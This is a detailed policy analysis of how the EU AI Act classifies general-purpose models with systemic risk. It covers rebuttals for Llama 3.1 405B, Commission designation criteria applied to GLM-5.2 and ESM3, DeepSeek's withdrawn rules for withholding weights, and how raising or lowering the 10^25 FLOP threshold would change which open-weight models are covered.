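The last two rows, which the Commission could cite, are poor evidence of parity. MMLU is an old test on which the best models have little room to improve, and ForecastBench scores lie close together, with even Llama 3 70B, a much weaker model, scoring 59.9. The Cybench result matters most for systemic risk because Cybench directly tests a dangerous skill.

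The Commission also considers how far a model's compute indicates that it is among the most advanced, and in this case compute evidently doesn't indicate that. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 14 points higher, Claude with slightly less compute and DeepSeek with about a tenth as much. The presumption uses compute as a proxy for capability when nobody has measured capability directly, but thousands of people have been able to test this model for more than two years.

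#### A trial of the method

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested a way of measuring high-impact capabilities on 33 models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They ran each model on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of scores that best captures the differences between the models.

A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on four benchmarks, each expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1, minus 5.25. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight (3.27), followed by MMLU-Pro (2.60), MATH Level 5 (2.30) and HumanEval (1.98).

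MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. The bar for high-impact capabilities was arbitrarily set at GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B fell short at 0.52, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which both used far less training compute, scored 1.83 and 1.11.

The Llama result is less reliable than it seems. Hobbhahn and colleagues measured 36% for Llama on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI and Meta both report 51%. Using Epoch AI's figures for Llama and GPT-4o on the two tests that Epoch AI also ran shrinks the gap between the models from 0.47 to about 0.1, and they tie at 128 on Epoch AI's own index. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures.

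The choice of reference model matters more than these discrepancies. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference by July 2025. In their table, o1-preview scored 2.79, too far above Llama's score for differences in testing to close the gap. The study is not the Commission's position, but the Commission has not published its own method.

#### Which case is stronger

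Meta has the better case if the Commission judges the model at the time of notification, as it promises in its guidelines. Two-thirds of the model's competitors outrank it, so it is not among the most advanced, and the evidence for this is public and easy to reproduce. The Commission's worries about unchanged dangers and precedent are reasonable, but they are objections to how the Act defines the class and don't show that this model meets the definition.

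Until the Commission accepts a rebuttal from Meta, Llama 3.1 405B belongs on any list of systemic-risk models. If it does, Meta would still have the ordinary duties of a provider from August 2027.

The presumption would be much harder to rebut for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the model's compute may exceed the threshold by only a tenth. DeepSeek says the model is three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning, which is about 4 to 7 points on the index at the recent rate of improvement. A gap that small might not cast obvious doubt on the presumption.

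### Whether anyone has tried

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a provider filing a rebuttal or of the Commission ruling on one.

A provider could easily have filed a rebuttal without the public noticing. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but not of those it has released, and providers do not have to announce that they have filed. Outsiders could not tell a model released after a successful rebuttal from one that the Commission had not listed.

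## Designation of a model by the Commission

Article 51(1)(b) of the Act allows the Commission to classify a model as systemic-risk by decision. The Commission can use this power when a model matches the leading systems but its developer may have used less than 10^25 FLOP, or methods that the official compute count mostly leaves out, such as distillation. The Commission doesn't have to prove how much compute the developer used, so it could also settle the status of models whose totals are uncertain, such as the later versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.

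### From suspicion to decision

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only the first kind of alert, so an alert based only on a model matching the capabilities of the leading models might not be a formal basis for designation. This has little practical effect, because the Commission could still act on its own initiative after reading the alert.

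The panel has to describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact point for the provider. Open weights make the facts much easier to collect because experts can download the model, remove its safety training and test the result without the developer's help or knowledge. For a closed model, they would have to rely on the provider's public service or persuade the Commission to request information for them.

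The AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit, before it uses its investigative powers in response to an alert. It doesn't have to designate the model afterwards. The Act doesn't describe a hearing before designation, but the provider should still have a right to respond under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, as it does before the Commission rejects a rebuttal.

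Suppose the Commission designates an open-weight model on 1 March 2027 and tells the provider the same day. The systemic-risk duties begin at once. The European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces the rules on what the provider can do next. From 1 September 2027, the provider can request a reassessment, giving objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider has to wait until 1 June 2028 to ask again. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months, but the duties continue unless the court suspends them.

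A provider will usually have a new reason to request reassessment. At the recent rate, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 7 points between March and September, so almost any designated model would have fallen further behind. Under Article 52(5), the Commission also decides whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, which suggests a comparison with current models. The Commission could answer that more people in Europe are using the weights than before, since reach is also a criterion.

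### Annex XIII applied to GLM-5.2

Annex XIII lists seven criteria without weighting them, and recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a useful test case because government bodies in the UK and the US have tested it and its training compute is probably below the threshold. The size figures below assume that it shares GLM-5's base model.

| Annex XIII criterion | GLM-5.2 |
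|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 744 billion, 40 billion of them active |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 28.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, quality unknown |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training by the formula, post-training unknown |
| (d) Types of input and output | Language |
| (e) Benchmarks, autonomy, adaptability and tools | About four months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks and six months overall |
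| (f) Reach in the EU market | Unknown |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Unknown |

The annex doesn't specify whether to count all parameters or only the active ones. GLM-5.2 has nearly twice as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but a tenth as many active ones. The Commission could cite the total as a sign of how much knowledge the model can store, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on a figure that a developer can raise by adding experts.

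The data criterion supports designation more strongly. Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5 on almost twice as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The criterion also covers data quality, so the Commission could use it to take distillation into account. Answers from a leading closed model are unusually good training data, but the compute count excludes the compute used to train that model.

Training compute is one of the criteria for designation as well as the basis of the presumption. It would count somewhat toward designating GLM-5.2, which is at two-thirds of the threshold, but hardly at all for a model at a hundredth of it. If a developer publishes no compute figure, the Commission can infer compute from training cost, training time or energy use.

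The criterion on inputs and outputs refers to the state of the art for each modality, so the Commission can compare a video generator with other video generators, but the criterion changes little for language models.

Benchmarks matter most in this criterion, which also covers how many tasks a model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how independently it works and which tools it can use. Publishing the weights affects several of these, because anyone can then train the model on a new task or connect it to any tool, whereas the provider of a closed model controls both.

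#### Equivalent to what?

To be designated under Article 51(1)(b), a model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities in point (a). The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and GLM-5.2 trails those models in both governments' tests.

Recital 111 appears to set a lower bar, describing designation as a way to reach models equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above the threshold, and GLM-5.2 is far better than either. The US testers put it close to GPT-5.2, which scores about 25 points higher than the two older models on Epoch AI's index. If matching those older models is enough, the Commission could designate most of the good open-weight models released since early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1.

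That seems too broad. A recital can't replace a definition, and the Commission compares models with the most advanced ones at the time when it considers a rebuttal. It would be strange to remove Llama 3.1 405B from the class because it trails the most advanced models, then designate another model because it matches Llama. Still, "equivalent" is looser than "match" and may cover a model that is a few months behind.

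#### Ten thousand registered business users

Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market when at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. People who download weights often don't register, and the annex doesn't specify with whom users must be registered.

"Registered" users might mean users registered with the provider. A developer that only uploads files would then have none, however many companies ran its model. Developers that also sell API access, as DeepSeek does, would have some, but the count would exclude companies that run the weights themselves.

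Another reading counts the business customers of any service that offers the model. The annex refers to availability, not use, so a model in a large cloud company's catalogue would be available to all of that company's business customers in the EU. A popular release could pass 10,000 such customers within a day, and the presumption would then cover nearly every well-known open-weight model.

The sensible reading lies between these two and counts businesses that signed up with the provider or a host to use this model. Nobody has the total, so the AI Office would have to collect figures from each host and remove the duplicates. Article 91 lets it demand information from the model's provider, but the provider may not have these figures.

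Download counts don't show how many businesses use a model. Two million downloads could come from a few hundred firms whose servers fetch the files automatically at each restart, or from a very large number of hobbyists. A single download can also serve every employee of a bank. Hubs may know the approximate location of a download but usually not whether a business made it. Licence forms that require a name and an employer before download come closer to a register of users, but they miss every copy that one user passes to another.

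The Commission can still find that an open-weight model has a high impact. The presumption only means that the Commission does not have to prove reach. When the presumption doesn't apply, the Commission can cite the number of modified versions on public hubs, the products known to run on the model, or a survey of firms. It can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act, and a criterion based on downloads or known products would suit open-weight models better than the current one.

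The Act sets no threshold for the number of registered end users. This number measures the popularity of a developer's app, and it also doesn't include people who download the weights without registering. A developer such as DeepSeek can have a popular app and heavily downloaded weights, with little overlap between the people who use each.

#### Could reach be enough by itself?

The words "capabilities or an impact" suggest that the Commission could designate a model for its impact alone. A small model, such as one of the smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen, might then qualify if many thousands of European firms had built it into their products, even if it were far less capable than the leading models.

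Article 3(65) is a strong argument against designating a model for its reach alone, because it limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A fault in a mediocre but widely used model could do widespread harm, but that harm wouldn't come from advanced capabilities. The counterargument is that Parliament and the member states must have meant something by "or an impact". A reading that respects both provisions is that wide reach can justify designating a model whose capabilities are nearly sufficient, but can't make up for weak ones.

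GLM-5.2 is a borderline case. The strongest argument for designating it is its cyber skills, since nobody can withdraw the weights. The strongest argument against is that the same reasoning would apply to every leading open-weight model, which would make designation a second threshold that the legislators didn't write. The Commission could probably defend a designation based on specific test results and evidence of use in the EU, but one based on general benchmarks alone would be much easier to challenge.

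### ESM3 and the problem of biology models

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue that the Commission should designate ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale.

ESM3 handles information about a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of the chain or a few keywords about function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can screen thousands of variants this way before making any in a laboratory.

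ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale has released the weights of only the smallest, which is on Hugging Face and GitHub and is free for academic and research use. It offers the two larger versions through an API with safety filters.

#### The danger

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. They rely on a mathematical argument from earlier research that making several steps easier raises the chance that an attack succeeds, even if no step becomes trivial.

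They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgements, based on ESM3's documentation and not on experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biology models are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Their chain treats getting the materials and avoiding detection as a single step, although these may be the hardest parts. The case for danger is plausible, but it has been tested far less than the evidence on GLM-5.2's hacking skills.

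#### The compute figure

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens, and conclude that even this one is ten times over the 10^23 sign of a general-purpose model. The figures don't fit together:

- 1.4 billion parameters: 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.
- 98 billion parameters: 6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

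Using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP would have required about 165 passes through the dataset for the small model, but only two or three for the large one. The figure is therefore almost certainly for the large model, which has 98 billion parameters. If the small model also went through the data two or three times, its training used roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below 10^23.

No version of ESM3 therefore seems to be both downloadable and above the indicator, because the downloadable version is too small and the version trained with enough compute is closed.

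#### The legal argument

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as a systemic-risk model, whichever route the Commission uses. The Act has no procedure for declaring a model general-purpose, so the Commission would have to show this in the designation decision itself. Its own guidelines weigh against doing so for models that do not generate language, on the ground that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. They also list models of physical systems among those too narrow to count as general-purpose.

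Qureshi and colleagues answer that ESM3 can perform many distinct protein tasks, such as generating new sequences, predicting shapes and labelling functions, with little retraining for each. The open version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion that recital 98 gives as a sign of generality. Recital 110 lists weapons development among the risks legislators had in mind. They put the most weight on the fact that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences at all.

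The annex's example of biological sequences would seem pointless if models that work with them could never be general-purpose. This argument is good but not decisive, because the example would cover a language model that can also read and write genetic sequences, which would be general-purpose on any view. The annex therefore shows that the Commission may consider biological abilities, but not that a model with no other abilities is general-purpose. The guidelines are only indicative, and a court might accept generality within one field, but five or six tasks that all concern proteins are a weak fit for "a wide range of distinct tasks".

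The definition of high-impact capabilities is a further obstacle because it refers to the most advanced *general-purpose* models. Those are language models, and nobody can sensibly rank ESM3 against them. The annex also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, so the Commission could instead compare ESM3 with other protein models. It would then have to show that ESM3, which was described in 2024, is still among the most advanced of these.

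Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. Besides designation, they propose that the Commission drop or widen the language criterion in its guidelines, that legislators allow designation of models that aren't general-purpose, and that the EU add biology models to its export controls on dual-use goods. Changing the Act would be the cleanest solution but would take the longest. Designating the downloadable version today would probably fail at the first step.

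### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office's visible enforcement has been the binding requests for information it sent on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered protection of the models against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent outside evaluation, and monitoring of models already on the market. An open-weight developer will find the monitoring questions hard to answer because it can't observe what people do with copies on their own machines.

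The recipients included several Chinese firms, which the Commission has not named. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed this in October and said the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, while warning that biological weapons could become a risk later, dpa reported. Cyber capability is therefore the most likely ground if the Commission ever designates an open-weight model.

A request for information doesn't designate a model or show that a company has a systemic-risk model. The copyright questions apply to ordinary models too. A Chinese developer that received the extra questions about Article 55 but considers its model outside the systemic-risk class could reply with its compute figure, which outsiders don't have.

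A provider that ignores a request or gives a false answer risks the usual fine. Inadequate answers can also lead the AI Office to evaluate the model, require corrective measures or, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

#### Designations and the public list

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a designation under Article 52(4) or of the official list of systemic-risk models. Neither point is certain, and a designation takes effect when the provider learns of it, even if the public doesn't know. Only a page published by the Commission could settle the matter, since lists on other websites have no legal standing.

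If the official list appears, it may not explain why each model is on it. A model that outsiders place below 10^25 FLOP of training compute could be listed because the Commission designated it or because its provider reported more compute than outsiders had estimated. A model's absence from the list will be weak evidence that it isn't a systemic-risk model for as long as providers of legacy models can wait until August 2027 to notify the Commission.

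### DeepSeek's rule for withholding weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, which includes conditions for releasing a model's weights. Until then it had presented openness as a general commitment, and in an earlier statement on its training methods it described releasing all its weights under the permissive MIT licence. The summary keeps the commitment to open weights but adds exceptions.

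DeepSeek soon took the document down. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), found that it was gone by 4 December but gives no reason for the removal. It is therefore unclear whether the policy is in force, under revision or abandoned. Journalists had described the document in some detail before it was removed.

In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the technology journalist 程 (2026) summarises a 12-page text that covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek places each new model at one of three levels for each risk.

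| Level | Capability in the risk area | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the standard evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier models | Needs a red-line analysis, strict mitigation and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Barred unless the red-line analysis documents a margin of safety |

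DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. For every model it proposes to release openly, DeepSeek runs tests without the filters that protect its online service, because the weights don't include those filters. It assesses the online service separately, so it could offer a model through the API without ever releasing the weights.

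DeepSeek's red lines are levels of danger that it won't accept. 观察者网 reports that the company took them from a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The red lines combine the setting in which people use the model, the likely attackers and the abilities that would help those attackers. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek concedes that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still emerging.

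#### How it compares with the Act

None of the detailed accounts of the policy mentions the AI Act or any other EU law, but the document is offline, and its full text may do so. The four risks closely resemble those in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. DeepSeek may have taken the list from there or from the Chinese framework.

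DeepSeek's risk management policy also uses the term "systemic risk", but as a synonym for "frontier risk", according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The Act's definition is narrower because the risk must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread along the value chain.

DeepSeek's L3 and the Act's high-impact capabilities both depend on a comparison with the best models available, so both become harder to reach as those models improve. But DeepSeek compares models within each risk area, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), so a model with an average overall ranking could still reach L3 for hacking alone. Under the Act, such a model would probably need a designation to count as a systemic-risk model. Conversely, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that trails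 the leaders in every area is a systemic-risk model under EU law but might only be L1 or L2 for DeepSeek.

The Act doesn't prohibit a provider from publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model if the provider meets its duties, while DeepSeek's policy could stop a release. The Commission ignores safeguards when it classifies a model, but DeepSeek's decision on an L3 model depends on the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

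The lower boundary has a weakness that the Act's test avoids. DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open-weight model available, so whenever Moonshot or Meta releases a better one, DeepSeek can publish a more capable model without a red-line analysis. The reasoning is that a model adds little danger if people can already download something as good. But if several developers apply the same rule, each release makes the next easier to justify, and freely available capability can rise a long way without anyone analysing the total risk. L3 limits this only while open models remain behind closed ones.

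DeepSeek also judges its own models under its AI risk management policy. For an L3 model, the policy requires DeepSeek to document the safety margin internally, and the available accounts include no duty to publish it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

The Commission could still use those records. An L3 rating would be DeepSeek's own finding that its model matches or exceeds the leading systems in a dangerous area, which is close to what a designation decision has to establish. The AI Office could obtain the rating through a request for information and rely on it under the benchmarks criterion. DeepSeek would then struggle to argue in a rebuttal that the model was ordinary.

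The Commission may not need to designate DeepSeek's current flagship, V4-Pro, because the model was probably already above the compute threshold. 程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess the systemic risks of a version called V4-Pro-0813, and that Concordia published the assessment on 25 November. The name suggests an update from 13 August. If DeepSeek made the update by training the model further, the added compute would make it still more likely that V4-Pro is in the class without designation.

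## How a change of the threshold would alter the list

The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can change it without a new law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*).

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, but it sets no date and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is needed. It gives two examples of developments that could justify one. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford a large training run, which is a reason to raise it.

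Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the training-compute threshold and add benchmarks. It does not appear to be able to replace training compute with another basis for the presumption, such as the developer's size. The Parliament and the Council (the national governments) would have to amend the Act to do that.

### The steps of a delegated act

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure:

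1. The Commission consults experts from each member state.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the Parliament and the Council.
3. Either of them can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both confirm that they will not object.

The Parliament and the Council can block the delegated act but not rewrite it. For the Council to object, governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population must agree. France and Germany have about a third of the population, so they could not stop a lower threshold by themselves.

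If the Commission adopted an act on 1 February 2027, the act would normally enter into force in early May, or in early August if the Parliament or the Council asked for more time. The later date falls almost exactly on the deadline for legacy models, so Meta could be preparing to comply for Llama 3.1 405B without knowing whether the presumption would still apply to it.

Article 51(3) has no rule for models already on the market. If the Commission raised the threshold, a model between the old and new figures would lose the presumption and would probably leave the class unless the Commission designated it. If the Commission lowered the threshold, models released years earlier could enter the class immediately. Providers of models released before August 2025 would still have until August 2027 to comply, but Z.ai would have no extra time for GLM-5. A fair delegated act would include a transition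 period.

A change to the threshold would affect open-source developers more than closed ones, because a model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro that left the systemic-risk class could also gain the open-source exemption.

### The pressure to change the figure

The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 drew public attention to whether the threshold should change. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that many models were probably already above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Regnier said that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks.

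His two observations call for different remedies. The Commission can raise the threshold if too many models exceed it, or lower it or test capability in another way if strong models fall below it. Pinsent Masons thought that raising the threshold would fit the Commission's drive to cut red tape, and that lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had achieved.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported a revision, though not necessarily the same one. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law, and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged.

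In their October 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing that threshold regularly. They did not think compute could track a fixed level of capability for long, because algorithms keep improving.

The Commission then seemed ready to review the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed the review among the year's priorities, after the procedural rules for enforcement. The note put systemic-risk criteria on a second list of "de-prioritised" items, though it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting them in 2026.

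The procedural rules came out in August, but there is still no new threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. In May, the Commission's page for providers described the threshold as under review.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act on the threshold. The Commission's online copy of Article 51 still gives the threshold as 10^25, but that copy reflects the Act as of 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones up to August 2028, none of which concerns the threshold. An act adopted in December could not take effect before March 2027 unless the Parliament and the Council both waived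 their right to object.

### How many models are above it

Legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when only four models in Epoch AI's database had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many would follow, using that database. Their method has three steps:

1. Project the world's total compute for AI. They combined two estimates of its growth, 3.4 and 6.3 times a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight. The result is about 4.1 times a year.
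2. Assume how much of that compute developers spend on training models that they release. Kumar and Manning used 40% for 2025 and 2026, and 30% for the next two years.
3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, about 90% of each year's training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue.

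They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, including the share of compute that the largest model takes.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median | 90% range | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 18 to 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 32 to 64 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51 to 119 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76 to 201 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 | 81 |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens this evidence. The 2024 result is a slightly better test. The method gave 23 models, compared with Epoch AI's count of 24, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the size of that year's largest model.

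Epoch AI's count reached 30 in mid-April 2025, after six releases in two months. At that pace, the total would have been about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the median forecast but within the range, though two months is a short period to extrapolate from. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that "tens of models" would cross the threshold in the coming months, which also roughly fits the forecast of 32 more models during 2026.

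These figures are not counts of systemic-risk models under the Act. Kumar and Manning included models that developers may never offer in the EU and video generators that may not count as general-purpose models, but they left out heavily modified versions. The database also covers only notable models, so it misses some, though probably few this large.

There are also fewer companies with extra duties than models above the threshold. In August 2026, the Commission sent safety questions to about ten firms with the most advanced models, according to TVN24. Each of those firms may have several models above the threshold, including old ones that few people still use.

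Even so, the forecast shows that a threshold of 10^25 would cover far more than the top 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend targeting. To cover only those, the threshold would have to be somewhat above 10^26 by the end of 2026, when 24 models are forecast to exceed 10^26. By the end of 2028 it would have to be above 10^27, because the median forecast is that 27 models will exceed that level.

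### Which open-weight models each figure would catch

The next table applies four possible thresholds to the open-weight models in the earlier sections. A model is in the "Above" column only if its developer has published a compute figure or a token count that puts it there.

| Threshold | Above | Probably above | Possibly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | Llama 3.1 405B and 70B, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3, R1, V3.2 and V4-Pro, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and K2.5, GLM-5 and its successors | Grok-2, Kimi K3, Mistral Large 2, 3 and 4, Mistral Medium 3.5, Muse Spark Open, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B, gpt-oss-120b | Grok-1, Muse Glimmer, K2-Horizon |
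| 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok-2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mistral Large 2 and 4, Mistral Medium 3.5, Muse Spark Open, GLM-5.3 |
| 5 × 10^25 | None | None | Grok-2, Kimi K3 |
| 10^26 | None | None | None |

#### A higher figure

If the threshold were raised to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would drop off the list, since its training took about 4 × 10^25. That seems sensible for a model now so far behind the leading ones.

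But a higher threshold would still leave out the stronger models that are already below 10^25, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5.

Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP would also remove from the list the two mixture-of-experts models that the present threshold probably covers. V4-Pro, at roughly 1.1 × 10^25, would be far below the new threshold. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 57 trillion tokens to reach 5 × 10^25, even if attention and post-training added as much compute as they did for DeepSeek's models. Meta's longest reported training run used 40 trillion tokens. Grok-2 could have reached 5 × 10^25 only if 20,000 H100s had trained it for about 73 days at 40% utilisation.

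Raising the threshold to 2 × 10^25 would remove V4-Pro from the list but keep Llama 3.1 405B, an older and weaker model that used over three times as much compute. No compute threshold could remove Llama and keep V4-Pro. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* calls this kind of mismatch a structural weakness of the compute test.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26 floating-point operations, no open-weight models would be on the list. The Biden administration chose that figure in January 2025 for export rules on model weights, which the Trump administration later withdrew. Grok 3 might become the only open-weight model above 10^26 if xAI publishes its weights, as Musk has promised.

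Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral's Large 2, Medium 3.5 or Large 4 crossed the current threshold of 10^25, but all three would almost certainly fall below a threshold of 5 × 10^25. This may explain some of the French interest in raising the threshold, though the public reports don't mention Mistral.

#### A lower figure

A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover nearly all the open-weight models that have come close to the frontier since early 2025, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. The number of open-weight models in the class would rise from about four to about two dozen.

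Many of the additions would be hard to justify. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, for example, date from 2024. OpenAI would have to assess the systemic risks of gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba those of Qwen3-235B. Any developer that relied on the open-source exemption for one of these models would lose that exemption.

The estimates are also most tightly clustered around the lower threshold. With the Commission's 30% margin, a model with an estimate between about 2.3 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 could be on either side of it. DeepSeek-V3, R1, V3.2, V4-Flash, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout are all in that range. At the current threshold of 10^25, the same margin leaves only two of the models with published token counts in doubt, Qwen2.5-72B and V4-Pro.

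Any model built on DeepSeek-V3's weights would also start above the new threshold, but most people who fine-tune it would use too little compute to become providers under the one-third test. Many more models would then meet the condition for the systemic-risk class without having a provider who owes the duties.

A lower threshold would also soon become less effective as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used less pre-training compute than V3, which is more than a year older. To stay below 3 × 10^24, developers could use even fewer active parameters or rely more on distillation.

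### Alternatives to a compute figure

Critics of the compute test want the Act to depend less on one training method. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) examine this in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, written for the think tank CERRE. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the project. According to CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, the compute threshold may favour particular technologies and business models without reliably measuring risk.

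Erben and colleagues defend compute as a measure on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies and other outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so the rules fall on the developers with the most money. The researchers concede that compute's link to capability has weakened, but find that the other measures do worse overall.

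#### A threshold that follows the largest run

The Commission could keep compute as the criterion but define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example as a tenth of it, so that it would not need to keep amending the figure. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would depend on information that developers often keep secret, and a developer's status could change because a competitor trained a larger model. It also would not help with efficient open-weight models. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which probably none of these models reach.

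#### Benchmarks

A benchmark test would directly measure capability, which the Act's definition refers to. It would work however the developer had trained the model, so distillation would give no advantage. It would also suit open-weight models, which the AI Office can test without the developer's help.

Choosing the tests and the pass mark is difficult. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, objects that benchmarks saturate quickly and lack common standards. It proposes keeping compute as the criterion for now and adding an optional capability test. An optional test would mostly help providers who want to leave the systemic-risk class, since no provider would choose a test that put its model in the class.

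The cutoff for a benchmark score matters as much as the cutoff for compute. If the class covered models within 8 points of the best score on Epoch AI's index, it would have included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, each 7 or 8 points behind a leading closed model. A 5-point limit would have excluded both, and the scores are too uncertain to support such a fine distinction.

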